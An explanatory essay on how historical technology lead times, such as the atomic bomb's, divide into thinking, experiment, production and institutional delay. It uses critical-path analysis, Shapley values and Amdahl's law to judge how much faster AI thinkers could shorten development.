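# How historical technology lead times divide into thinking, experiment, production and institutional delay

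## What is a technology lead time, and why does it matter how it divides?

A technology's lead time is the calendar time from a stated starting event, such as a scientific discovery, to a stated end, such as the technology's first effective use. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The atomic bomb's lead time between those two events was about six years and eight months.

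The total lead time alone does not explain why a technology took so long. In any given month, a project may be waiting for an idea, a test result, a delivery or a signature, and shortening one of these waits may not shorten the others. These four kinds of waiting cover most cases, and a household building a kitchen extension will probably meet all of them.

*Thinking time* is calendar time in which the project waits for theory, design, calculation or interpretation. On a building project, for example, the builders may have to wait for an engineer to work out what size of steel beam will hold up the back wall. *Experiment time* is the wait for people to prepare and run a test, a measurement, a prototype trial or a clinical trial, such as digging a trial pit to see how deep the clay goes before the foundations are laid. *Production time* is the wait for plants, materials or finished units,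 such as windows that take eight weeks to make. *Institutional delay* is calendar time in which the next step was possible but waited for attention, money, permission or organisation, as when complete and correct drawings sit in a tray at the planning office.

All four parts of a lead time are measured in calendar days, not hours of effort. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and a separate figure of about six hours for the work a reviewer puts into each round. Although the reviewer's work is thinking, peer review counts almost entirely as institutional delay, because the manuscript spends most of those weeks waiting for somebody to pick it up.

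### Where the clock starts

The length of the atomic bomb's lead time depends on when one starts counting, and no fact about the bomb settles that choice. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) starts from the discovery of fission and gets six and a half years: about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, starts from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, and gets a little under three years to the first test. Both starting points are reasonable, but the second gives a lead time less than half as long.

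"The 1942 commitment" also has no single date. President Roosevelt returned the proposal with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The Army set up its Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August, according to the department's *Timeline of Events*. Groves arrived in September, the month Ord uses. The department's *Difficult Choices* puts Roosevelt's final authorization in December, and the web history *The Manhattan Project* dates his approval of the full-scale plants to 28 December. The start could also be dated to October 1939, when Roosevelt approved uranium research, which a Department of Energy history (2010) describes as only the first of many decisions.

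| Starting event | Date | Months to Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | about 80 |
| Roosevelt approves uranium research | October 1939 | about 70 |
| Roosevelt's tentative approval of a bomb | 19 January 1942 | 43 |
| Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | 13 August 1942 | 36 |
| Groves takes charge | September 1942 | about 35 |
| Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | 28 December 1942 | 31 |

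The lead time could also be counted from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction. That would make it twelve years, the first five of which passed before anyone knew that uranium nuclei split.

The starting date changes the division as well as the total. Of the 80 months after fission, about 45 had passed before Groves was in charge. Ord describes the American effort in much of that period as stuck in a badly run committee with few resources, and puts its spending before the major commitment at $15 million, against $1.8 billion afterwards. A clock that starts in September 1942 leaves that whole stretch out, along with whatever institutional delay it contained. A clock that starts at fission makes delay a candidate for the largest share. (Only a candidate, because research went on throughout: Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley did not discover plutonium until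 February 1941.)

The choice of end point matters less for the total. Stopping at the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 instead of Hiroshima takes off only three weeks, but it also changes which bomb is being measured. Trinity tested a plutonium device that worked by implosion, while the Hiroshima weapon fired one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel. According to Ord, the uranium bomb was conceptually simple but needed a gigantic industrial effort to supply its material, whereas the hardest problems of the plutonium bomb were conceptual and technical. So the two end points could lead to rather different conclusions about what held the project up.

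A forecast that uses a historical lead time therefore has to start from the same point as the historical case. For a well-funded effort that already has its orders, the forecast should use the three years rather than the six and a half, if the basic science is equally far along.

### The claim that reasoning is the bottleneck

The division matters now because some writers expect decisive technologies very soon after machines take over research. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent things far faster than people could. She thinks that after a year or two they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes this passage in its July 2026 newsletter essay *The missing half of AI futurism debates*.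 In a February 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said there is a "pretty good chance" of something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050, driven by AI "automating all intellectual activity".

JS Denain and Anson Ho split the argument into two steps. The first is that once AI systems do all of AI research, they quickly become much better than human experts, which Denain and Ho find quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems could build the science-fiction technologies within a couple of years. This step also assumes that a shortage of extremely able workers is the main thing holding technology back, and they are not convinced.

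An example shows how much the second step requires. Suppose a technology would take human researchers twenty years to develop. For it to arrive in two, everything other than thinking has to fit into two years, however fast the thinking goes. If experiments, factories and permits account for half of the twenty years, the technology would still take ten years even if thinking were instantaneous.

Someone who holds Cotra's view could answer this in two ways. Thinking might make up nearly all of the lead time. Or a huge supply of thought might shrink the other parts too, for example by replacing experiments with calculation or by designing factories that can be built faster. The way historical lead times divide is direct evidence about the first possibility but only indirect evidence about the second, because no past project had such a supply.

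In some fields, nearly the whole lead time is thinking time, so fast thinkers greatly shorten it. Pure mathematics, for example, needs no factory or specimens. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model and in October 2026 released 722 manuscripts of results. The average result used the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

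Elsewhere he expects other things to become scarce: well-chosen questions, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision. He also raises the objection that choosing and checking are partly reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. He answers that a model cannot use a measurement nobody has made.

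In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy suggests that AI could address perhaps 90 percent of what slows down pure mathematics and perhaps 30 percent of what slows down commercial aviation. By Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design for the gain from speeding up part of a job, even a perfect AI would then advance mathematics about ten times as fast and aviation only about 1.4 times as fast. Duraisamy offers the percentages as illustrative guesses, but they show how much the overall speedup depends on the share of delay that AI can address.

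Drug development is the usual example of a lead time in which thinking takes up only a small share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models only the human mental effort in work with AI. It explicitly excludes laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval, which it treats as a separate, additional bottleneck. Even if an AI designed the perfect drug candidate in seconds, the drug would still need years of trials.

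Some people who expect rapid change doubt that reasoning would stay the bottleneck. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that once artificial general intelligence exists inside data centres, physical embodiment and infrastructure become the main limit on its influence in the world. He forecasts a rapid and radical transformation of the economy to overcome that limit. This second way out depends on how quickly robots and factories can multiply.

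### Epoch's missing half

Denain and Ho complain that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI systems might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. They point out that a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, whoever makes it, yet "almost nobody" works out how hard nanotechnology or a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's light) would be for a given kind of AI to develop.

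They propose that an analyst first pick a technology and define it concretely, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The analyst then specifies what the AI can do. Each system might be able to replace a remote worker and run on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, or the analyst might fix the number of AI workers, their speed and the machinery they control. Finally, the analyst estimates how long the job would take or what resources it would need.

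Denain and Ho know of one public example that meets the specification. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Other work comes close but doesn't meet it. Economists study how AI would affect GDP growth, but we can't tell from a growth rate when brain uploading will be possible. Other writers cite fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, as proof that physical things can multiply fast, but Denain and Ho consider this weak evidence about AI. The most similar work is exploratory engineering, which works out a plausible technical route to a future device, usually without any assumption about AI labour.

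Denain and Ho cite past successes to answer the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and argued in 1903 that liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead on communications satellites. Denain and Ho admit that they selected these cases to make the point. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something was feasible, but neither success is evidence that anyone can estimate how long development will take, which the last step of the procedure often requires. Estimating a duration requires figures for how long the tests, factories and approvals take, and the record of finished projects is the place to look for them. Tsiolkovsky's 41 years are one lead time that somebody could try to divide.

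They have a better answer to a second objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the top human experts, could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the weaker systems probably could not, the analysis would at least show which extra abilities the claim depends on.

### Who has tried to measure the division

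The question predates Epoch's essay. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked how much of science is cognitive work and how much is running experiments in the real world, and whether anyone had tried to quantify it. The comment was part of a discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The reply gave criteria instead of a number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation) and others were using these criteria to compare plans for ending the period of danger from AI. They were how much physical experimentation a plan needs, how fast the experiments can run, how many can run in parallel, and how hard the equipment is to build and operate. The person replying expected large speed advantages from artificial general intelligence, and so treated the time experiments take as an important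 limit.

These are good questions to ask about any project, but they concern a future plan, and the commenter had asked for a measurement. He also asked whether any organisation studied the subject by observing research in universities. Others suggested a funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, and a research project, AI Impacts, which seemed to him better set up for literature reviews and surveys than for collecting data in laboratories.

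Few authors have set out to divide a lead time to learn how much of it faster thinking would save, and the relevant evidence is still scattered. Historians can supply dates, but they often measure effort in dollars or person-years. Project managers have methods for finding which task delayed a project, but apply them mostly to construction and construction lawsuits. Economists study how far one input can substitute for another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, for example, Benjamin Jones (2025) derives AI's effect on a research field from the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks, and proposes measuring these quantities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, suggests estimating the weight of cognitive labour in research from labour's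 share of the whole economy. Surveys record how scientists spend their time, but usually for purposes unrelated to lead times.

Hebenstreit and colleagues are among the few who came close to measuring this division. They asked eight senior biomedical researchers to break down projects that each had led from conception to publication. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive tasks took 73 percent of that, or about 52 months. If those months were all thinking time, the claim that thinking is the bottleneck would look strong, at least for this kind of research.

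The 73 percent is better read as a rough upper limit on thinking time. The survey counts every task except carrying out experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. The researchers named publication among the three most time-consuming tasks, and much of that time is spent waiting for someone to get to the manuscript. The figure also rests on eight people's recollections of projects that ended with a journal article, not with a technology in use. The researchers disagreed about how far AI could shorten publication. Several thought a very large speedup plausible, while one wrote that the speed of peer review and of co-authors' responses "cannot be changed".

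## How can months be assigned to a cause when stages overlap?

Percentages like the ones the biomedical researchers gave are easy to interpret when a project's stages happen one after another, because each month belongs to a single stage. In most large projects, though, stages overlap. Builders pour the foundations of a plant while engineers are still working on the machine that will go inside, and a month in which both happened could count towards either stage.

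In an invented example, a ministry takes 10 months to approve a new device. Engineers then spend 6 months designing it and another 12 testing the design in experiments. Builders also start on the plant as soon as the ministry approves the device, and they need 24 months. Assembly takes 2 months once the plant and the tested design are both ready. The five durations add up to 54 months, but the project takes only 36 because the 18 months of design and experiments happen while the plant is being built.

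The thinking in this project is the six months of design, which make up 11 percent, 8 percent or none of the total, depending on the method.

### The critical path and float

The standard method for overlapping stages is to find the longest chain of dependent jobs in a project, now called the "critical path". The method comes from the chemical company DuPont, where a manager asked the engineer Morgan Walker to look into scheduling around Christmas 1956, as Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM*. Walker worked with James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, and they called this sequence the "main chain". The name "critical path" came from the team behind PERT, a similar system that the US Navy developed to keep track of about 3,000 contractors and agencies on the Polaris missile programme.

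The critical-path method needs a list of jobs, with the duration of each and the jobs that must finish before it can start. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) treats waiting for a delivery or for an authorisation of funds as a job like any other, so institutional delay can lie on the critical path.

The planner first works forwards to find the earliest dates. In the invented project, approval ends at month 10. Design can then run until month 16, followed by the experiments until month 28, while construction runs from month 10 to month 34. Assembly needs both the plant and the tested design, so it starts at month 34 and ends at month 36.

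Next the planner works backwards from month 36 to find the latest each stage can start without delaying the project. Assembly has to start by month 34, so construction has to start by month 10, which is also the earliest it can start. The experiments could start as late as month 22, and the design as late as month 16.

The gap between these dates is the *float*, the time by which a step can slip without moving the finishing date. If E is the earliest time a job can start, L the latest time it can finish and d its duration, then:

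float = L − E − d

Construction has a float of 34 − 10 − 24 = 0 months, and design has 22 − 10 − 6 = 6. The experiments share those six months with design, so they have no float left if design slips by half a year. Approval, construction and assembly have no float and form the critical path.

In real projects, most jobs have float. When Kelley and Walker's method had its first live test, on a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and DuPont's regular schedulers had left three of those off their own list. Since professionals made these omissions while planning a current project, it seems wise to be careful with a participant's memory, decades later, of what caused a delay.

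### Four ways to divide a lead time

The easiest method is to add up how long each stage lasted, which requires only start and end dates. Design then accounts for 6 of 54 months, or 11 percent. But the project took 36 months, so the sum counts 18 of them twice. The method also leaves out gaps between stages when nothing happened, and institutional delay often consists of such gaps.

Tracing the critical path, the longest continuous chain of work, avoids the double counting. The *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (SCL, 2017), guidance on disputes about late buildings from the Society of Construction Law, a British body, describes how to trace this path for a finished project by working backwards from the actual completion date. In the example, this assigns 10 months to approval, 26 to construction and assembly, and none to design and experiments, which adds up to 36. But the analyst has to know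 which job was waiting for which, and archives record this much less reliably than they record dates.

A waiting period is particularly easy to miss when it has no name. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives an example from house-building in *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path*. A heating system inspection appears critical only because the schedule attaches two days of the contractor's paperwork to it without listing them separately. A manager who tried to speed up the inspection would leave the paperwork delay untouched, and a historian who counted all three days as experiment time would misclassify the same two days.

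The critical path can also change during a project. SCL warns that tracing the path backwards from the end does not detect such changes well. A job that worried everyone for a year may not appear on the traced path, because another job finished later.

For a forecast, it is often more useful to know how far the finishing date would move if one kind of delay disappeared and the rest stayed the same. Devaux (2012), in *The Drag Efficient*, calls the time saved by removing one critical job its "drag" and gives a rule for computing it. If no other work runs in parallel, a job's drag is its whole duration. Otherwise, its drag is the smaller of its duration and the smallest float among the parallel jobs. In Devaux's example, a 20-day task adds only 3 days to the project because a parallel task has 3 days of float, while a 5-day task adds all 5.

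To compute the time saved by removing a stage, the analyst also needs the durations of the parallel work and has to assume that they would have stayed the same. That assumption is doubtful because contractors often slow down on purpose when they know another job is running late. *Construction Delay Analysis Techniques* (2013), a review of methods for dividing delays, describes the principle as "why hurry up and wait". The engineers in the invented project may have spent 12 months on experiments only because nobody needed the results sooner. If they could have finished in 8 months, removing construction would save 10 months rather than the 6 implied by the recorded durations.

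The remaining method compares actual dates with targets, so it requires a plan and explains only the overrun. Suppose the ministry had promised its approval in 4 months but took 10, and everything else ran to schedule. The plan was then 30 months and the overrun was 6. Approval accounts for all of the delay but only 28 percent of the 36-month lead time. This difference matters when reading the Congressional Budget Office's delay categories for nuclear plants. An optimistic target can also produce a recorded delay when no time was wasted.

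There is no single correct way to divide even an overrun between causes. *Construction Delay Analysis Techniques* uses the example of an imaginary garage that took 51 days to build instead of 40, with the owner and the contractor each causing some of the delay. Five standard methods attribute between 4 and 9 of the 11 extra days to the owner. One of them attributes 6 days to the owner and 8 to the contractor, a total of 14, because it doesn't account for the builders having begun to overlap some of the jobs.

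### Why savings do not add up

The invented project gives odd results when one removes its stages singly and then in combination:

| Stages removed | New total (months) | Saving (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 36 | 0 |
| Experiments | 36 | 0 |
| Approval | 26 | 10 |
| Construction | 30 | 6 |
| Construction and design | 24 | 12 |
| Construction, design and experiments | 12 | 24 |

Removing the 24-month construction stage saves only 6 months, because assembly then has to wait for the experiments, which end in month 28. Removing design saves nothing as long as construction still takes 24 months. But removing both saves 12 months, twice the sum of the separate savings. Both zero and six months are therefore correct answers for how much time removing design saves, depending on whether construction is still there.

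Game theory offers a way to settle on one number. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, shares out a joint result among the people who produced it, and Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa (2024), in *Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects*, use it to divide the cost of a late project among its activities. The same idea works for months. Remove the stages one at a time, note how much each removal saves, and repeat this for every possible order. A stage's share is its average saving over all the orders. If v(S) is the saving from removing a set of stages S, and n is the number of stages, then the share of stage i is:

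share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of stages in the set.

No other stage runs alongside approval or assembly, so removing approval always saves 10 months and removing assembly always saves 2. The other three stages can be removed in six orders. Removing design saves 6 months in the three orders where construction has already been removed and nothing in the other three, an average of 3. Removing experiments saves 12 months in those same three orders and nothing in the others, an average of 6. Removing construction saves 6, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 24 months across the six orders, an average of 15. The five shares add up to 36 months.

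| Category | Adding durations | Critical path | Saving if removed alone | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking (design) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Experiment | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Production (construction, assembly) | 26 | 26 | 8 | 17 |
| Institutional (approval) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | 54 | 36 | 18 | 36 |

The Shapley average is a sensible way to divide a project's months among its activities. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that their version is the only rule under which, for any two activities, dropping the first changes the second's share by the same amount as dropping the second changes the first's. The average is misleading as a forecast, because speeding up design alone could not finish the project 3 months sooner. The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. If the analyst lists construction as two 12-month phases, its share rises from 15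 months to 16 and the experiments' share falls from 6 to 5, although the project itself has not changed.

### Masked delay

Design and experiments in the invented project are an example of *masked delay*, in which a slow step has no visible effect because a slower one runs at the same time. Lawyers often argue about this because somebody has to pay for the lost time. SCL describes a contractor whose own problems push completion from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks later, the client orders a change that would by itself have delayed completion from 1 to 14 February. One view is that the contractor and the client both caused the delay in those two weeks, because either problem would have been enough. The other is that the client caused none of it, because the building was going to be late anyway.

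SCL recommends the second view but admits that older English appeal cases may support the first. *A comprehensive review of delay analysis techniques for solving concurrent delays* (2024) reports that there is still no consensus that existing methods can handle such complicated cases.

For lead times, the choice depends on what one wants to know. If only thinking gets faster, shortening masked thinking time does not make the project finish sooner, and SCL's preferred view gives the right answer. If factories and approvals might get faster too, the masked months matter, because they will delay the project once those other stages shorten.

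Masking can badly distort how a delay is divided between causes. In *Forensic Schedule Analysis Methods*, Livengood and Kelly (2014) invented a bridge project that finished 316 days late, and chose the cause of each delay themselves. Four respected methods attributed 164, 114, 165 and 31 of those days to the owner. The last method deleted all of the owner's delays and recalculated the finishing date. Because the contractor's delays remained, the date moved by only 31 days, and the other 285 were attributed to the contractor. Livengood and Kelly conclude that this method could be reconciled with the others only by running it twice, once without the owner's delays and once without the contractor's. A historian who removed institutional delay from a project and attributed all the remaining time to science and engineering would make a similar error.

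Masking is probably worst in rushed projects. Kelley and Walker point out that as a planner shortens the critical jobs, more of the other jobs become critical too. In a well-run crash programme, several chains of work may therefore finish at almost the same time. Removing any one kind of delay would then save very little time, even if removing all of them would save years.

Delays can also grow. The bridge schedule in Livengood and Kelly's test allowed no asphalt work between mid-December and mid-March, so a three-week slip in summer could become a three-month delay by pushing the paving into winter. An annual budget round could similarly lengthen a short delay in a research project.

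### Why money and working hours are a poor guide

Spending and staff numbers are poor substitutes for dates because they don't show which job is holding up a project. An expensive job can sometimes run months late without delaying the project. Devaux points out that a week's work by a minimum-wage labourer can cost a project more than a week's work by a Nobel laureate in physics, if the project is waiting for the labourer and not for the physicist.

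A stage's share of the labour can differ substantially from its share of the calendar time, as it did in the development of the critical path method. Kelley and colleagues later estimated, partly from memory, that the method took 1,842 working days of labour over 27 months. The mathematical model and algorithm took 83 of those days, less than 5 percent. But this stage spanned about 13 percent of the calendar time, from early January 1957, when Kelley first met Walker about the problem, to 25 April, when he had a complete write-up.

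By the end of July, the computer program could schedule a small test plant. Because of holidays and other business, the team then had to wait until 26 October to present the results to DuPont's chief engineer. The labour estimate has no entry for this gap of nearly three months. The team used the time to improve the programs, so it was not all waiting. The 1959 paper dates the demonstration to September, which would make the gap shorter.

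Surveys of working hours have the same limitation. They can show, for example, that a scientist spends a third of the week writing, but not whether the writing delays anything.

### A common table for the cases

The same kind of table can be used for the atomic bomb, radar, insulin and nuclear plants, showing how many months on the critical path fall into each of the four categories. To fill it in, an analyst fixes a starting event and an end, then works backwards from the end, identifying at each point what the project was waiting for and when that wait began. Each stretch of time goes into one category, or into more than one if the record is unclear.

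For this reason every category has a low and a high reading. The low reading includes only the months that clearly belong there, and the high reading adds the months that might. Suppose the ministry's files show that for 3 of its 10 months it was waiting for a safety calculation from the engineers. Those months were thinking time if the ministry would have acted as soon as it had the answer, and institutional delay if the file would have sat there anyway. The invented project's table would then look like this:

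| Months on the critical path (own estimate) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0 | 3 |
| Experiment | 0 | 0 |
| Production | 26 | 26 |
| Institutional | 7 | 10 |

The low readings total 33 months and the high ones 39, but any actual division has to total 36. The readings are labelled "own estimate" because they are judgements based on published dates, not figures taken from a historian. They are precise to the month at best. SCL notes that delay analysis is rarely accurate to the day, and that is for building sites, which may have monthly progress records.

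If every other step took as long as before, faster thinkers could save at most the thinking months on the critical path, which is 3 months in the example. The actual saving may be smaller, because shortening this path could leave another chain of work as the longest.

The limit can fail in two ways. Saving a few weeks may let a project avoid a winter or meet a budget deadline, so that it finishes months earlier. Better thinking may also shorten the other steps, as it did at DuPont's Louisville works, where the average maintenance shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly because the planners had a better schedule.

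## How much can faster or more numerous thinkers save if the other stages stay the same?

If thinking takes up 30 months of a project's 120-month critical path, thinkers who needed no time at all would cut the project to 90 months. The project would run 1.33 times as fast, which is the most that faster thinking alone could achieve. This calculation uses Amdahl's law, which comes from an argument about computers.

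### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, disagreed with engineers who thought that single computers had reached their limits and that further gains would come from linking many processors together. Amdahl (1967) estimated that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing work were data-management "housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve it, but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit such a machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors worked on the rest. Halving the housekeeping would still leave 20 percent of the original work, and a job cannot run more than five times as fast if a fifth of it stays as slow as before.

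Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a job takes time T, and somebody makes a share f of it s times as fast. The untouched part still takes (1 − f)T, and the accelerated part now takes fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives:

speedup = T / [(1 − f)T + fT/s] = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). This is the *Amdahl ceiling*, the largest overall speedup available when only one part of the work gets faster.

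| Share accelerated (f) | Speedup, s = 10 | Speedup, s unlimited | Ten-year project, s = 10 | Ten-year project, s unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 9.1 years | 9 years |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 7.75 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 | 1.9 years | 1 year |

If thinking takes up half of the lead time or less, it hardly matters whether AI systems think ten times or ten thousand times as fast as people, because the difference is at most six months in ten years. At 90 percent it matters a great deal, and so do small errors in the estimated share. The maximum overall speedup is 6.7 times for a share of 85 percent, 10 times for 90 percent and 20 times for 95 percent. The 73 percent that the eight biomedical researchers reported would give a maximum of 3.7 times, and that share includes a good deal of waiting counted as thinking.

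Even in software, which seems to be all thought, a tool may speed up only a small share of the work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, suggests a rough schedule in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. With that schedule, a tool that wrote code instantly would make projects only 1.2 times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes the same calculation for hardware design, assuming that engineers spend 20 percent of their time producing candidate designs. Making that stage 20 times as fast makes the whole process 1.235 times as fast, and the limit, if the stage took no time at all, is 1.25. Both results assume that the tool does only one job. An AI agent that also plans, debugs and tests accelerates a larger share of the work.

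When several stages get faster by different amounts, each stage's share is divided by its own factor:

speedup = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ), where the shares add up to 1

Suppose the 120-month project consists of 30 months of thinking, 48 of experiments, 24 of production and 18 of institutional delay. Making thinking a hundred times as fast shortens the project to 90.3 months. Doubling the speed of experiments and production, with thinking unchanged, shortens it more, to 84 months. Both changes together shorten it to 54.3 months, a speedup of 2.2. Institutional delay still takes 18 months, so its share of the total rises from 15 percent to 33 percent.

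The faster thinking saves 29.7 months in either case, which makes the original project 1.33 times as fast and the project with quicker experiments and factories 1.55 times as fast. So faster thinking speeds up a project by a larger multiple when the slow physical stages have already been shortened.

AI companies now have to distinguish between how much more productive their researchers become and how much faster their research progresses. Anthropic's system card for its model Mythos Preview mentioned a fourfold productivity gain among staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation, that the company would be equally happy without the model if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed. Yet Anthropic put the gain in its overall research and development "well short of" 2x. A July note from METR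 (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains that researchers could become more than twice as productive without doubling overall progress, because research also needs computing power. The note includes a guess that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, which corresponds to a 70 percent share for researchers' work in Amdahl's formula. On that guess, a true fourfold gain would have more than doubled overall progress, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own overall estimate.

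### Faster, more and better thinkers

"More intelligence" can mean faster thinkers, more thinkers or better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew roughly this distinction in his 2014 book on superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster. A collective one combines many smaller minds and suits work that divides into parts, and a quality one can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

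Forecasts often increase researchers' speed, number and ability all at once. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company whose researchers get 50 times as much working time per calendar year, become 50 times as numerous and all match the best in the world, while the company's computing power stays the same. Their best guess is that its algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast, which is less than the increase in speed alone. Even so, under Amdahl's formula, a twentyfold speedup requires that no more than 5 percent of the original time was spent waiting for things the new workforce cannot speed up.

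They support the guess with a comparison in the other direction. A company with a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody above today's average would presumably get at most a tenth as much done, so the opposite change ought to help by a similar factor. They acknowledge that the two directions need not match. A wheat field with a hundredth of the water yields far less, for example, but a hundred times the water barely helps. They doubt that this asymmetry matters much in AI research, because computing power there has varied by a factor of more than ten million since 2012 without progress stalling. Few other technologies have kept progressing while their laboratory and factory capacity varied that widely.

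A simple model separates the three improvements. Many projects consist of *design-test cycles*, each a round of reasoning followed by an experiment whose result the next round needs. If a project takes N cycles, and each needs t weeks of thinking and e weeks of experiment, the total time is:

T = N(t + e)

| Change | Cycles (N) | Thinking (t) | Experiment (e) | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
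| None | 20 | 2 | 4 | 120 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 84 | 1.43 |
| Instant thinking | 20 | 0 | 4 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Half as many cycles | 10 | 2 | 4 | 60 | 2 |
| Instant thinking, half as many cycles | 10 | 0 | 4 | 40 | 3 |

Faster thinking shortens only t, so with these numbers it can speed up a project by a factor of at most 1.5, however many cycles the project needs. Better thinkers may need fewer cycles, because they choose more informative experiments or learn more from each result, and each cycle they avoid saves both thinking and experiment time. Halving the number of cycles therefore saves more time than instant thinking does. With half as many cycles, the total time would be no longer than before even if the better thinkers spent eight weeks thinking in each cycle instead of two.

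Faster thinkers can also use their speed to think more in each cycle. At ten times human speed, they can do twenty weeks' worth of human thinking in two weeks. A team that takes the full two weeks in every cycle will finish in less than the table's 84 weeks if the extra thought eliminates more than 6 of the 20 cycles. The model includes no evidence on whether extra thought can reduce the number of experiments.

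Extra thinkers reduce t only as far as they can divide the work among themselves. This is Amdahl's original problem, with people in place of processors. If half of each two-week round of thinking consists of separate calculations and the other half is a chain of inferences, unlimited staff cuts the round to one week and the project to 100 weeks. If the whole round is one chain of inferences, the project still takes 120 weeks.

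### Why numbers help less on sequential reasoning

Brooks objected to measuring work in "man-months" because the unit implies that people and months are interchangeable. He thought this was true of reaping wheat or picking cotton, where workers don't need to talk to one another. But adding people does not shorten a nine-month pregnancy, and he thought the same applied to much of debugging, because a programmer often has to fix one fault before the next becomes visible.

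Most software work lies somewhere in between. It can be divided, but each new worker needs training, so the total training effort rises in proportion to the number of workers. If everyone's part also has to fit everyone else's, the number of pairs who must coordinate among n workers is n(n − 1)/2, which is 3 for three people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred.

In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a task of 12 person-months, and the first month's work takes them two. If only that part was underestimated, 9 person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them. By the end of that month at least 7 person-months remain, and five people can do only 5 in the last month. The manager would have needed to add four people just to cover the training, and more to cover redividing the work and the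 longer testing. Brooks summed this up, "oversimplifying outrageously", as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks's law is about late projects. A team that is large from the start does its training early, when it does less harm. But the need to do some tasks in order limits how much time extra people can save, whenever they join. Brooks wrote that the number of months a project takes depends on these sequential constraints, and that the largest useful staff depends on the number of independent subtasks. A manager can therefore use fewer people over more months, but often can't finish in fewer months by using more people.

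AI workers could avoid most of the training and some of the communication that Brooks describes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and context as the old ones, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects this might allow a large one-off increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

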